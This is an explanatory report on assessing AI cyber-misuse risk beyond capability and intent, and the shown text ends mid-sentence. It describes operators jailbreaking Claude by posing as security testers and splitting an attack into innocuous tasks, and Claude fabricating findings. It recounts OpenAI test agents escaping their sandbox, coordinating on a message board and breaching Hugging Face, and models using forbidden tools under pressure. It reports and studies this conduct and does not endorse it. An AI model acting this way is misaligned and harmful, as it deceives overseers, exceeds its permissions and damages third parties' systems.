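# Assessing cyber misuse risk from AI systems beyond capability and intent

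## What does it mean to assess a cyber threat by capability and intent?

A cyber attack is a deliberate attempt to use computers to steal information or to disrupt, damage or take over the systems that hold it. Governments, companies and hospitals can't prepare for every possible attacker, so they try to work out which ones deserve attention. This work is called threat assessment. Analysts have long judged each possible attacker by what the attacker is able to do (capability) and what harm the attacker aims to cause (intent). Someone with plenty of both is a serious threat, but a skilled hacker who means no harm is not, and neither is an angry former employee who doesn't know how to break in.

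AI systems that can carry out parts of an attack themselves make capability and intent less reliable guides to risk, because people can now use skills they never learned and harm can occur without anyone intending it. Most assessments still start with those two factors.

### From missiles to malware

Intelligence agencies used the pair before anyone wrote it as a formula. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee called its 1947 survey of the Soviet Union *Soviet Interests, Intentions and Capabilities*, and the CIA gave an estimate of 1950 nearly the same title. The formula came in 1958, when the American political scientist J. David Singer published *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the defence analyst's adage "threat = capability x intent" back to this article, where it had a slightly different form:

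Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer's equation described how threatened a government feels, based on its estimates of a rival's capability and intent. People now often quote it without the words "perception" and "estimated", as if it measured the danger itself.

Singer was writing about disarmament. If either factor falls to zero, so does the product, which means that a government can remove a threat by taking away the means or by changing the other side's mind. Singer wanted to work on the means, by handing weapons over to the United Nations. As Greenhough observes, that never caught on, and the Cold War threat went to zero because the Soviet Union fell and the intent went with it. ("Zero" is generous, since the missiles were still there and a later government could want different things.)

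In 1998, Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, gave a clear illustration of the version that multiplies capability by intent. Britain and France could each have destroyed several dozen American cities with submarine-launched missiles, but American warning officers spent no time on this because neither government wanted to do it. By contrast, Betts saw ample reason to think that Libya and Iran might each try a nuclear attack if they could, but no reason yet to think that either could.

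Computer security took the habit of assessing threats by capability and intent from national intelligence, along with much else. *Cyber threat intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes a discipline that applies intelligence methods to malware samples, network records and criminals' forum posts instead of troop movements and procurement records. Analysts still ask much the same questions. Andy Piazza, a threat analyst, built a method for rating attackers by intent and capability around the kind of question executives ask, such as whether China is more dangerous to their company than Iran.

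Defenders also added a third factor, opportunity. A threat needs all three together, according to *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, an article on threat intelligence. Opportunity means a way in, such as an unpatched server or a careless supplier. Unlike with intent and capability, the defender has some control over it. As a SecurityWeek column puts it, "We are vulnerable because we deploy vulnerable systems." For terrorism, *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (Williams, 2009) multiplies capability and intent by authority, which is roughly whether the group's own culture and supporters would approve of that kind of attack on that kind of target.

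### The scales, and what their zeros mean

The most detailed public version of the model is NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes security guidance for US federal agencies, and many private organisations use it too. The guide rates a hostile actor on three scales, with targeting (how closely the actor has fixed on a particular victim) as the third. Condensed, they look like this:

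| Level and score | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10) | Very sophisticated and well resourced; can keep up continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function; hides only as far as the goal requires | Pursues one organisation, down to particular staff and suppliers, using what earlier attacks revealed |
| High (8) | Sophisticated; can mount several coordinated attacks | Wants to undermine critical functions, or to hold a position for doing so later; hides carefully | Pursues one organisation after reconnaissance |
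| Moderate (5) | Moderate skill and resources; can mount several successful attacks | Wants specific sensitive data, or to disrupt systems from a foothold; takes some care to hide | Pursues particular valuable organisations using public information |
| Low (2) | Limited skill and resources | Wants critical data or disruption; indifferent to detection | Looks for easy victims within a valuable class |
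| Very low (0) | Very limited skill and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface; indifferent to detection | May have no particular target |

The intent column is odd because it combines how deep a harm attackers seek with how much trouble they take to stay hidden, rather than measuring how badly they want to attack. Even the bottom row, which scores 0, describes a vandal who wants to do damage and has a little skill.

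Multiplying the scores for capability and intent gives a threat of zero if either score is zero, but adding them does not. Both versions are in circulation. *National Security Military Threat Assessments* (2025), a blog essay, describes a model used by official bodies in Britain as intention plus capability, and credits it to Singer, who multiplied the two. The essay then says a threat requires both elements, which fits a product but not a sum. The "plus" probably just means "and", but an analyst who enters it as addition in a spreadsheet gets a different ranking of threats than one who multiplies.

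### Two attackers and one hospital

Suppose a hospital's security team is rating two groups, with scores invented here for illustration. The first is a criminal gang that locks up victims' files and demands money. It has moderate skill, wants to disrupt systems from a foothold, and doesn't much care which hospital it hits. The second is a state's intelligence unit, which has far more skill and money but has so far shown no interest in hospitals. The team gives the unit a true zero for intent, meaning no wish to attack, which is lower than anything in the table above. A third line shows the same unit after a political crisis, when its government decides it wants to be able to shut down hospitals whenever it chooses.

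| Attacker | Capability | Intent | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| State unit, no interest | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| State unit, after the crisis | 10 | 8 | 80 | 18 |

Adding the capability and intent scores ranks the gang and the uninterested state unit equally, which does little to help a hospital decide how to spend its one security budget. Multiplying them correctly ranks the gang higher, but the state unit's zero for intent removes it from the list, even though a single decision abroad could make it the top threat with no change in its capability. Multiplication is therefore only as reliable as the assessor's confidence in the zero scores.

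NIST's guide offers a lookup table for likelihood and sets no formula for combining the scores. The assessor judges how likely an actor is to start an attack, then how likely the attack is to do harm once started, and reads the overall level from the table. The gang rates "high" on the first and "moderate" on the second, so the overall level is moderate. The uninterested state unit rates "very low" and "very high", which gives low, so it stays on the list. After the crisis, its ratings are "high" and "very high", which give very high. The guide works like multiplication in one case, where an organisation may drop a kind of attack from consideration if it has identified no adversary capable of it.

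A threat is a possible source of harm, while risk combines how likely the harm is with how large it would be. Capability and intent mostly affect the likelihood, so they don't measure risk by themselves. If the hospital keeps tested backups and drills its staff in working on paper, the risk falls because a successful attack would do less damage, even though the gang is as skilled and greedy as before. Greenhough calls threat and risk interchangeable, and in loose usage they are, but a team that treats them that way will struggle to explain how backups reduce risk without changing the gang.

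There is also disagreement about whether a threat requires intent. If it does, an administrator who wipes the patient database by mistake is not a threat. NIST counts him as one, because its definition covers any event that could do harm through an information system, including accidents and power cuts. It rates the sources of these unintended events by the range of their effects and does not score intent. NIST's standard guide therefore already covers unintended harm, though it was written with human error and hardware failure in mind.

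### What the model takes for granted

Analysts who use this model treat skill as something an attacker owns. They assess a group's people, training, tools and money, and expect that assessment to hold for a while. They also expect capability to change more slowly than intent, which is often reasonable. In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), the security researcher Herbert Lin wrote that an adversary's intentions can change faster than its capabilities, and that judgments of intent are generally less reliable, especially where capabilities take years to build.

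Attack software also leaves far fewer visible signs than a missile programme, which needs factories and test sites that satellites can photograph. Lin recalls President Lyndon Johnson saying in 1967 that such photographs had shown how many missiles the enemy had, and that earlier American guesses were "way off". Copies of attack software cost nothing, so counting them is pointless, and an outsider can't tell what a program will do without taking it apart. Lin's example is the Slammer worm of 2003, a self-copying program that infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A flaw in how it picked targets had slowed it down, but nobody could have known that without inspecting the code.

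Counting trained people works little better, Lin argues, because the skill of an adversary's best operators almost certainly matters far more than their number. Both measures assume that the skill belongs to people, an assumption that AI calls into question. When evidence is scarce, analysts tend to assume the worst case. They imagine an attacker that has every weapon it could possibly have and makes no mistakes, facing a defence that performs as it does on an average day. Such a comparison will always favour the attacker, even one that is no stronger than the defender.

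To assess intent, an analyst must first identify the actor, who is often unknown in attacks over computer networks. Lin imagines an attack on the United States from machines in a country called Zendia. The Zendian government may have ordered it, but the attackers could also be junior officials acting on their own, angry citizens, a criminal gang working for the state, or outsiders who had hijacked Zendian computers. The technical traces may look the same in every case. The attacker's conduct over time can help tell them apart. Rheinwerk Computing's *core concepts of cyber threat intelligence*, a publisher's introduction to the field, describes an intruder who spends six months in an energy company's network, patiently gathering data, and takes this as a sign of a state rather than a gang seeking quick money. That inference is reasonable, but it could be wrong.

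The last assumption is that whoever holds the intent weighs the consequences of acting and can therefore be deterred. Robert Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* describes deterrence as depending on the punishment an actor expects and how likely the actor thinks it is. NIST's guide includes a milder form of the idea, called threat shifting, in which attackers notice defences and respond by waiting, picking a softer target, using more resources or changing their method.

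The model has still lasted for good reasons. It is quick to teach, and it stops people from spending money to defend against every possible attack. It also helps defenders distinguish measures that act on intent, such as sanctions and arrests, from those that close off opportunity, such as patching. And its assumptions were roughly true of the most important attackers. The most damaging operations needed scarce experts working together for a long time. Few organisations other than states could assemble them, and states have diplomatic relations, interests and something to lose.

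### Terms for attacks that involve AI

The models at issue are mostly large language models. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and determine what the model does. By itself it only produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can repeatedly plan a step, carry it out and read the result as it works towards a goal. The code, tools and memory around the model are called its scaffolding, or harness. The same model can do much more in a good harness than in a poor one, so a claim about an AI system's capability is partly a claim about its harness.

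The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. This difference affects the safeguards developers can use against misuse. The developer of a closed-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), monitor use and ban accounts. The developer can't monitor or ban someone who runs a downloaded copy, and that person can try to train the refusals away.

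Attacks on networks tend to pass through stages. The attacker studies the target, gets in, secures lasting access and wider permissions, moves on to other machines, and finally carries out their goal, such as copying files or making them unusable. Attackers also skip stages and return to earlier ones. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which divides it into tactics (what attackers are trying to achieve at a given point) and techniques (how they do it). ATT&CK gives analysts a common language for describing attacks, but it doesn't measure how dangerous an attacker is.

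RAND, an American research institute, introduced a scale of five operational capacity levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft. OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, OC3 crime syndicates and insiders, OC4 the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies, and OC5 those agencies' top-priority operations. The hospital's criminal gang would be at about OC3 and the state unit at OC4. The scale is meant to measure capability, but its top level also partly reflects intent, because an operation reaches OC5 only if a government wants the result badly enough.

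## Does an attacker's skill still show how dangerous they are?

Rating attackers by their skill made sense when that skill was slow to acquire. An intruder who could work through a bank's internal network had usually spent years learning how, and a beginner couldn't do it. AI models have made skill a less reliable sign of how dangerous an attacker is. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

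One criminal doesn't show how common this is. The fullest public evidence also comes from Anthropic, because the provider of a closed-weight model can see what its users ask for. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They concluded that an attacker's skill and range of methods have become weak indicators of risk. That conclusion depends a good deal on how they measured risk.

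### What the banned accounts used AI for

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned others over the same year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to analyse. They summarised each account's activity, identified the methods described in the summary, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' behaviour. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

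The data contain about 17 observations per account. The median account used 16 distinct techniques, so an observation is probably one technique seen in one account. If so, the data show the variety of what people did with Claude but very little about how much of it they did. Someone who asked for help with a single phishing email and someone who sent a million of them would each add one observation.

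The 832 accounts mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of these, 560 (67 per cent) used it to develop malware, 65 per cent to disguise files or code, and 55 per cent to get past or disable security software. Far fewer used it once they were inside a victim's network. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others on the same network.

Those 54 accounts are 6.5 per cent of the total, but lateral movement makes up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, because the observations include every technique that every account used. Quoting 0.7 per cent as the share of attackers who use AI for lateral movement would understate that share about ninefold.

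Very little of this was new to defenders. Verizon used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, in its annual report on data breaches. According to jcmunera's *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), a security practitioner's account of that report, the median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. In that year, AI mostly helped people use known techniques, some of which they were presumably using for the first time.

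### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. It is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | How clear the person's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence shows about them, and how they try to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model can help with the harm in question, and which interface the person uses |
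| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible consequences, based on ratings from safety classifiers and investigators |

The first part still counts the attacker's capability and intent, which share 35 points with two other signals. The model's capability comes under "vulnerability", which here means what the model can contribute, although in computer security the word normally means a weakness in the victim's system. An account gets more points for using an agentic coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, or the API (which lets a program send requests to the model), because both make it easier to automate an attack.

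Guru and colleagues deliberately add the scores, whereas the traditional formula multiplies, and they give two cases to explain why. In one, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) that can spread itself. In the other, someone who clearly intends harm has built working malware but hasn't used it yet. Multiplying would reduce the first case to zero for lack of intent and the second for lack of impact, but Anthropic would want to know about both.

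Suppose the experimenting user gets 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact (scores invented here). The total is 50, higher than the study's average of 46.8 for accounts that Anthropic banned as malicious. That seems a sensible result for a company deciding which activity to investigate. But ARiES doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, a limitation the researchers accept. It ranks cases by how much concern they deserve and doesn't measure risk.

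### What the high scorers had in common

Guru and colleagues tested whether skill goes with risk. They first removed the skill grade from the risk score so that they weren't comparing skill partly with itself. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means the two show no tendency to rise together and 1 means they rise in perfect step. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

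Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, makes the same point more simply. The least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so an analyst who saw only the list of techniques would struggle to tell the two groups apart. This is one of the more robust results because it doesn't depend on ARiES's weightings.

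The choice of interface didn't help identify the more dangerous accounts either. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code. Those that used only the chat window scored about the same as those that used only the API or only coding tools, even though the score awards extra points for the API and coding tools. Either the bonus is small or the chat users made up the difference in other parts of the score.

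Lateral movement distinguished the high scorers more clearly than any other technique. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, nearly 10 points above the overall mean. Several other kinds of hands-on work inside a network were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts than in the whole sample. These included copying stored passwords and planting web shells, which are hidden scripts that let an attacker send commands to a web server.

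Some of the 10-point gap is built into the score. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives the highest risk weight to lateral movement, password theft and web shells, so an account that does these things scores higher partly because the researchers had already judged them serious. They took skill out of the score before testing skill, but they report no such correction for lateral movement, so the published figures don't show how much of the gap would remain. Their judgement may well be right, since most defenders would worry more about an intruder who is spreading through their network than about one who is still writing emails. But the researchers assumed this from the start, so it shouldn't be reported as a finding.

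The real correlation between skill and the rest of the score could be stronger than 0.28, because the skill grades may contain errors. Claude graded each person's technical sophistication from their prompts and their use of tools. When someone works through a coding agent, the agent does much of the tool use, so a beginner with a good agent may be graded too high. An expert who types short, careless prompts may be graded too low. Random errors like these push a correlation towards zero.

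ARiES also measures how much the AI contributed. An elite hacker who asks Claude for one small script might score low and still be extremely dangerous because of abilities the hacker already had. A weak correlation is therefore good evidence that people at every skill level got substantial help from the model. It is much weaker evidence that unskilled attackers do as much harm as skilled ones, because the study didn't measure harm across all its accounts well enough to determine that.

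### Did attackers become more dangerous during the year?

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first six months to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are moving towards riskier activities without needing to become more skilled, but they concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. If Anthropic got better at spotting live intrusions in the second half of the year, its sample would contain more of them even if attackers hadn't changed.

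"Medium or higher" also sounds worse than it is. jcmunera reports that in Verizon's version of the data, fewer than eight of the 793 accounts (under 1 per cent) were at high or critical risk. Nearly all the growth was from low to medium.

The techniques changed little. The median account used 16 in both halves of the year, and preparation remained much more common than work inside networks. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts on a system, rose by 8.9 per cent and automated theft of data by 6.2 per cent. Development of malware and other resources fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. These modest shifts seem unlikely to have moved more than a fifth of the accounts up a category, unless many were already close to the line between low and medium or something other than technique raised their scores.

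The direction of change is still believable, because the techniques that grew are ones people mostly need after breaking in. But the size of the jump is a poor estimate of how much more dangerous attackers became.

### The espionage campaign that scored 100

One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"), got the maximum score. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

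The operators had built a harness around Claude Code. They first chose a target and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The harness then divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies examined the targets, looked for weaknesses, tried the passwords they found and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The harness kept track of the operation and carried results from one stage to the next.

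People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an exploit and using it, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times performing several operations per second, which no human team could match.

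Claude also made things up. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important find. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic saw this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but that assessment describes the models of September 2025. Researchers now test directly how much of an attack newer models can complete alone.

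The list of methods shows little of this. Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics for GTG-1002, which put it level with dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Its tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for testing security, and the group put its own development work into connecting them to Claude.

Guru and colleagues conclude that this group stood out for its orchestration, meaning that an AI agent linked many steps into one operation and decided what to do next. The operation's logs support this conclusion, especially the pace of the requests and the contrast between minutes of human work and hours of Claude's. The score of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because no part of ARiES measures orchestration directly, and a state-backed group that used Claude Code to break into government agencies would presumably have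 scored near the top of all three parts anyway.

This is also a strange case to cite as proof that skill no longer matters. An account can score 100 only with full marks for threat, the part of the score that includes the attacker's skill, and Anthropic itself called the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The operators had used their skill to build the harness, so they no longer had to use it on each intrusion.

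### Why ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration

ATT&CK breaks an attack into separate actions and gives each an identification number. This works well for comparing incidents and checking which actions a company's defences would detect. But orchestration can't be added to the list as another action, because it is how the actions connect, including who or what chose the next one, how quickly, and whether anyone had to approve it.

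MITRE's record of the GTG-1002 campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, illustrates the difficulty. It has 26 entries, while Anthropic counted 30 techniques, so the number depends on who does the mapping. One entry covers the group obtaining access to an AI, and another covers the documentation that Claude generated during the campaign. Most of the rest could describe a human intruder who scans a network, creates an account and reads a database. The descriptions beside the entries repeatedly mention Claude Code, but an analyst who compared campaigns by their entries alone could mistake this one for a few weeks' work by a competent team.

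Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the same problem in detection. Taken one at a time, the requests Anthropic received looked like ones a security engineer might reasonably make, and the commands the victim saw looked like routine work by its own staff. Only someone who followed the sequence could see the attack, as access grew deeper and the data coming out became more organised.

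Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for autonomous decisions and the chaining of techniques that would cut across the existing ones. Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE. MITRE has a separate AI catalogue, ATLAS, but *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents it as a guide to attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't fill this gap.

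The researchers used version 18 of ATT&CK, and MITRE has since released two more versions. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 19 split "defence evasion", the study's largest category, into two in April. Version 20, released in October, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The gap that Guru and colleagues described may therefore be narrower now.

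### How much skill still matters

All 832 accounts came from one company, and all had been caught. The study therefore leaves out attackers who hid well, used other companies' models, or ran a downloaded model, which leaves no logs with a provider. Irregular also warns that a capable group can split a campaign among several providers so that each sees only a fragment. Skilled attackers are the most likely to do these things, so the study may have missed some of the people who would have shown that skill still indicates how dangerous an attacker is.

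It also treats each account as one attacker, which isn't always true. GTG-1002 alone used more than one account.

Later evidence comes from individual cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) used stolen access keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. In another, a criminal broke into a software provider and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what has become possible rather than what is typical.

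Anthropic concludes from them that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". This claim is about attackers' identity, though it's easy to mistake for one about how dangerous they are. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* explains that investigators have for decades taken polished operations as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. If that inference fails, any estimate of intent based on it also fails.

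A highly skilled attacker is still a reason to worry, and skilled people were behind the most serious campaign in the study. But the evidence suggests that a low capability rating is less reassuring than it used to be. A hospital's security team that rated someone 2 out of 10 for capability on NIST's scale could once expect that person to fail at anything difficult. Now the result depends partly on which model and harness the person can get, which the rating doesn't cover.

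Anthropic's summary of the June study proposed the harness as a more durable sign of a dangerous attacker, since somebody has to design it. By September, the company reported that freely available attack frameworks reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had built, and that every class of attacker it had investigated was now working in a similar way. So attackers can also get by without some of the skill needed to build a harness. People with training still seem to get a lot out of these systems, though. Two undergraduates were among the operators whose automated research found more than a dozen possible new security flaws in a single month. Both studied computing, and one had already been an intern at a security company.

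## What can replace intent when no person means harm?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and nothing published so far suggests that anybody wanted them to. OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. The agents left their test environment and searched for anything that would help them pass.

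According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's earlier public statement (2026) said they also got into four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

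The warnings began weeks before the break-in, and the victim went public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff decide that it needn't stop |
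| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| July 20 | After new alerts, OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
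| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Suppose Hugging Face's security team had rated OpenAI as a possible attacker in June. OpenAI would have scored 10 for capability and 0 for intent, which multiply to zero, and NIST's lookup table would have given "low". With the hospital's uninterested state unit, the danger was that a government might change its mind. The break-in happened even though OpenAI's intent never changed and its score of zero was correct throughout.

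NIST's guide covers unintended harm under accidents and equipment failures, but the agents fit badly there too because, unlike a power cut, they try another route when the first one fails. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing, while the rest steadily opened a path. A defender would have needed to respond as if to a determined intruder.

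### Three cases that look alike to the victim

In the most familiar case, a person intends the harm and delegates the work to an AI system, as GTG-1002 did in its espionage campaign. Intent is still as informative as ever, and the analyst only needs to account for the fact that some of the attacker's capability comes from the AI.

A person who means no harm can be reckless if they know an agent might do serious damage and let it run anyway. For example, they might give it wide permissions and no monitoring so that it finishes the job faster. They score zero for intent, but an analyst can still assess their conduct by asking what they knew and which precautions they skipped.

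A system can also choose a harmful means when a person sets a harmless goal and takes what seem to be sensible precautions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes possible examples, in which Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

The July incident is mostly of this last kind, though some would call it reckless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* emphasises the alerts in May and June, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. If so, that looks more like carelessness than recklessness, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk.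 The Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI, so more evidence may emerge.

### Assessing capability alone

One option is to leave intent out of the assessment. If a system can break into a hospital, the hospital should assume that some copy of it will try, for whatever reason. OpenAI gave other organisations similar advice after the incident, telling them to assume that models may find unknown flaws, exploit them and attack security controls.

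This approach is right for deciding how strong a barrier should be. It doesn't require guessing at anyone's aims, and a test environment has to contain the model inside it no matter how well the model is expected to behave.

Capability alone works much less well for deciding what to worry about first. By that measure, British and French submarines would have ranked near the top of America's list of nuclear threats. Models with similar abilities can also use them quite differently, and a capability test can't detect the difference.

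To measure the most a model can do, a developer has to remove the limits on it, which also gives any tendency to misbehave the most room to do harm. The July incident illustrates this problem. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced refusals, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and in some runs with far more room for reasoning than its customers get. It wasn't measuring the tendency to misbehave at the time.

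### Measuring propensity

Propensity is how often an AI system takes harmful actions under given conditions, regardless of what its user wants. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built *PropensityBench*, a large public test of propensity. They argue that most safety evaluations test what a model can do and neglect what it would do if it had the means.

Each scenario gives a model a task and two tools that can complete it. One is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. The model is told that both tools achieve the same result, so choosing the harmful one doesn't require extra skill. The cybersecurity scenarios take their harmful actions from ATT&CK. The others cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-proliferation, which means an AI copying itself or gathering resources without permission.

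The catch is that the safe tool never works. Every correct call returns an error, along with an assurance that the fault lies elsewhere. If the model doesn't turn to the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of rising pressure, from more and more senior people, about a deadline, lost money, scarce resources, its own replacement, the prospect of more power, or weakening oversight. It gets up to twelve turns at each level. With 979 scenarios and six kinds of pressure, there are 5,874 tasks. The score is simple:

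PropensityScore = scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool ÷ scenarios run

Sehwag and colleagues then repeated the test with a harmless-sounding name for the forbidden tool. A tool that announced it would force higher privileges to read some logs became one that just enabled direct access to them. Its function and the warnings about it stayed the same. These are the results for six of the twelve models, in per cent:

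| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name | Cyber scenarios only, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 | 16.0 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 |

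Without pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe. Under pressure, Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. The average rate of forbidden tool use across all twelve models rose from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent under pressure, and to 64.2 per cent with the harmless names. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this, because when asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden in over 99 per cent of cases.

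Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79 per cent is the share of tests in which it used the forbidden tool at least once during up to 156 turns, when nothing else could finish the task. It doesn't mean that the model would do harm in four jobs out of five. The model could avoid the tool only by giving up. ExploitGym put its agents in much the same position by accident, so the test is less unfair than it may seem. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. PropensityBench had tested the relevant condition eight months earlier, although with older models.

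Sehwag and colleagues also compared propensity with a common measure of general ability. They found a correlation of only about 0.10 and concluded that the two are largely separate. But with just twelve models, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.6. It is good evidence that more capable models aren't automatically safer, but weak evidence for anything more precise.

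### Means, motive and opportunity

Propensity, or how often a system behaves in a certain way, can replace intent. Another option is to assess means, motive and opportunity, as detectives do. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies use these three factors to report on models they run internally, which new laws in California and New York require them to assess.

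They apply the same three headings, motive, means and opportunity, to misbehaving AI and to malicious employees. For an employee, evidence of motive includes vetting and a record of security violations. For a model, it includes tests that tempt it to misbehave, logs of past misbehaviour, attempts to interpret its internal workings, and cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Means covers what the model can do, and opportunity covers its permissions and how closely it is watched.

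By July 7, OpenAI had evidence under all three headings. Its agents had already taken over an internal system, showing they had the means. Since May, agents with tasks they couldn't complete had been trying to get around their restrictions. A security alert had also failed to stop a run, showing they had the opportunity. Someone who saw all this evidence together might well have kept the tests switched off. That is easier to say in hindsight, because OpenAI only established after the incident, by reviewing old training records, that this kind of probing had increased during training and had sometimes earned rewards.

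Some months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had used the same three factors to assess whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down. OpenAI's July agents weren't quite a rogue deployment, because OpenAI launched them itself. But hundreds of them spent days on a project that no person had approved, so the forecast holds up well.

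The most ambitious version turns the factors into a number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, calculate:

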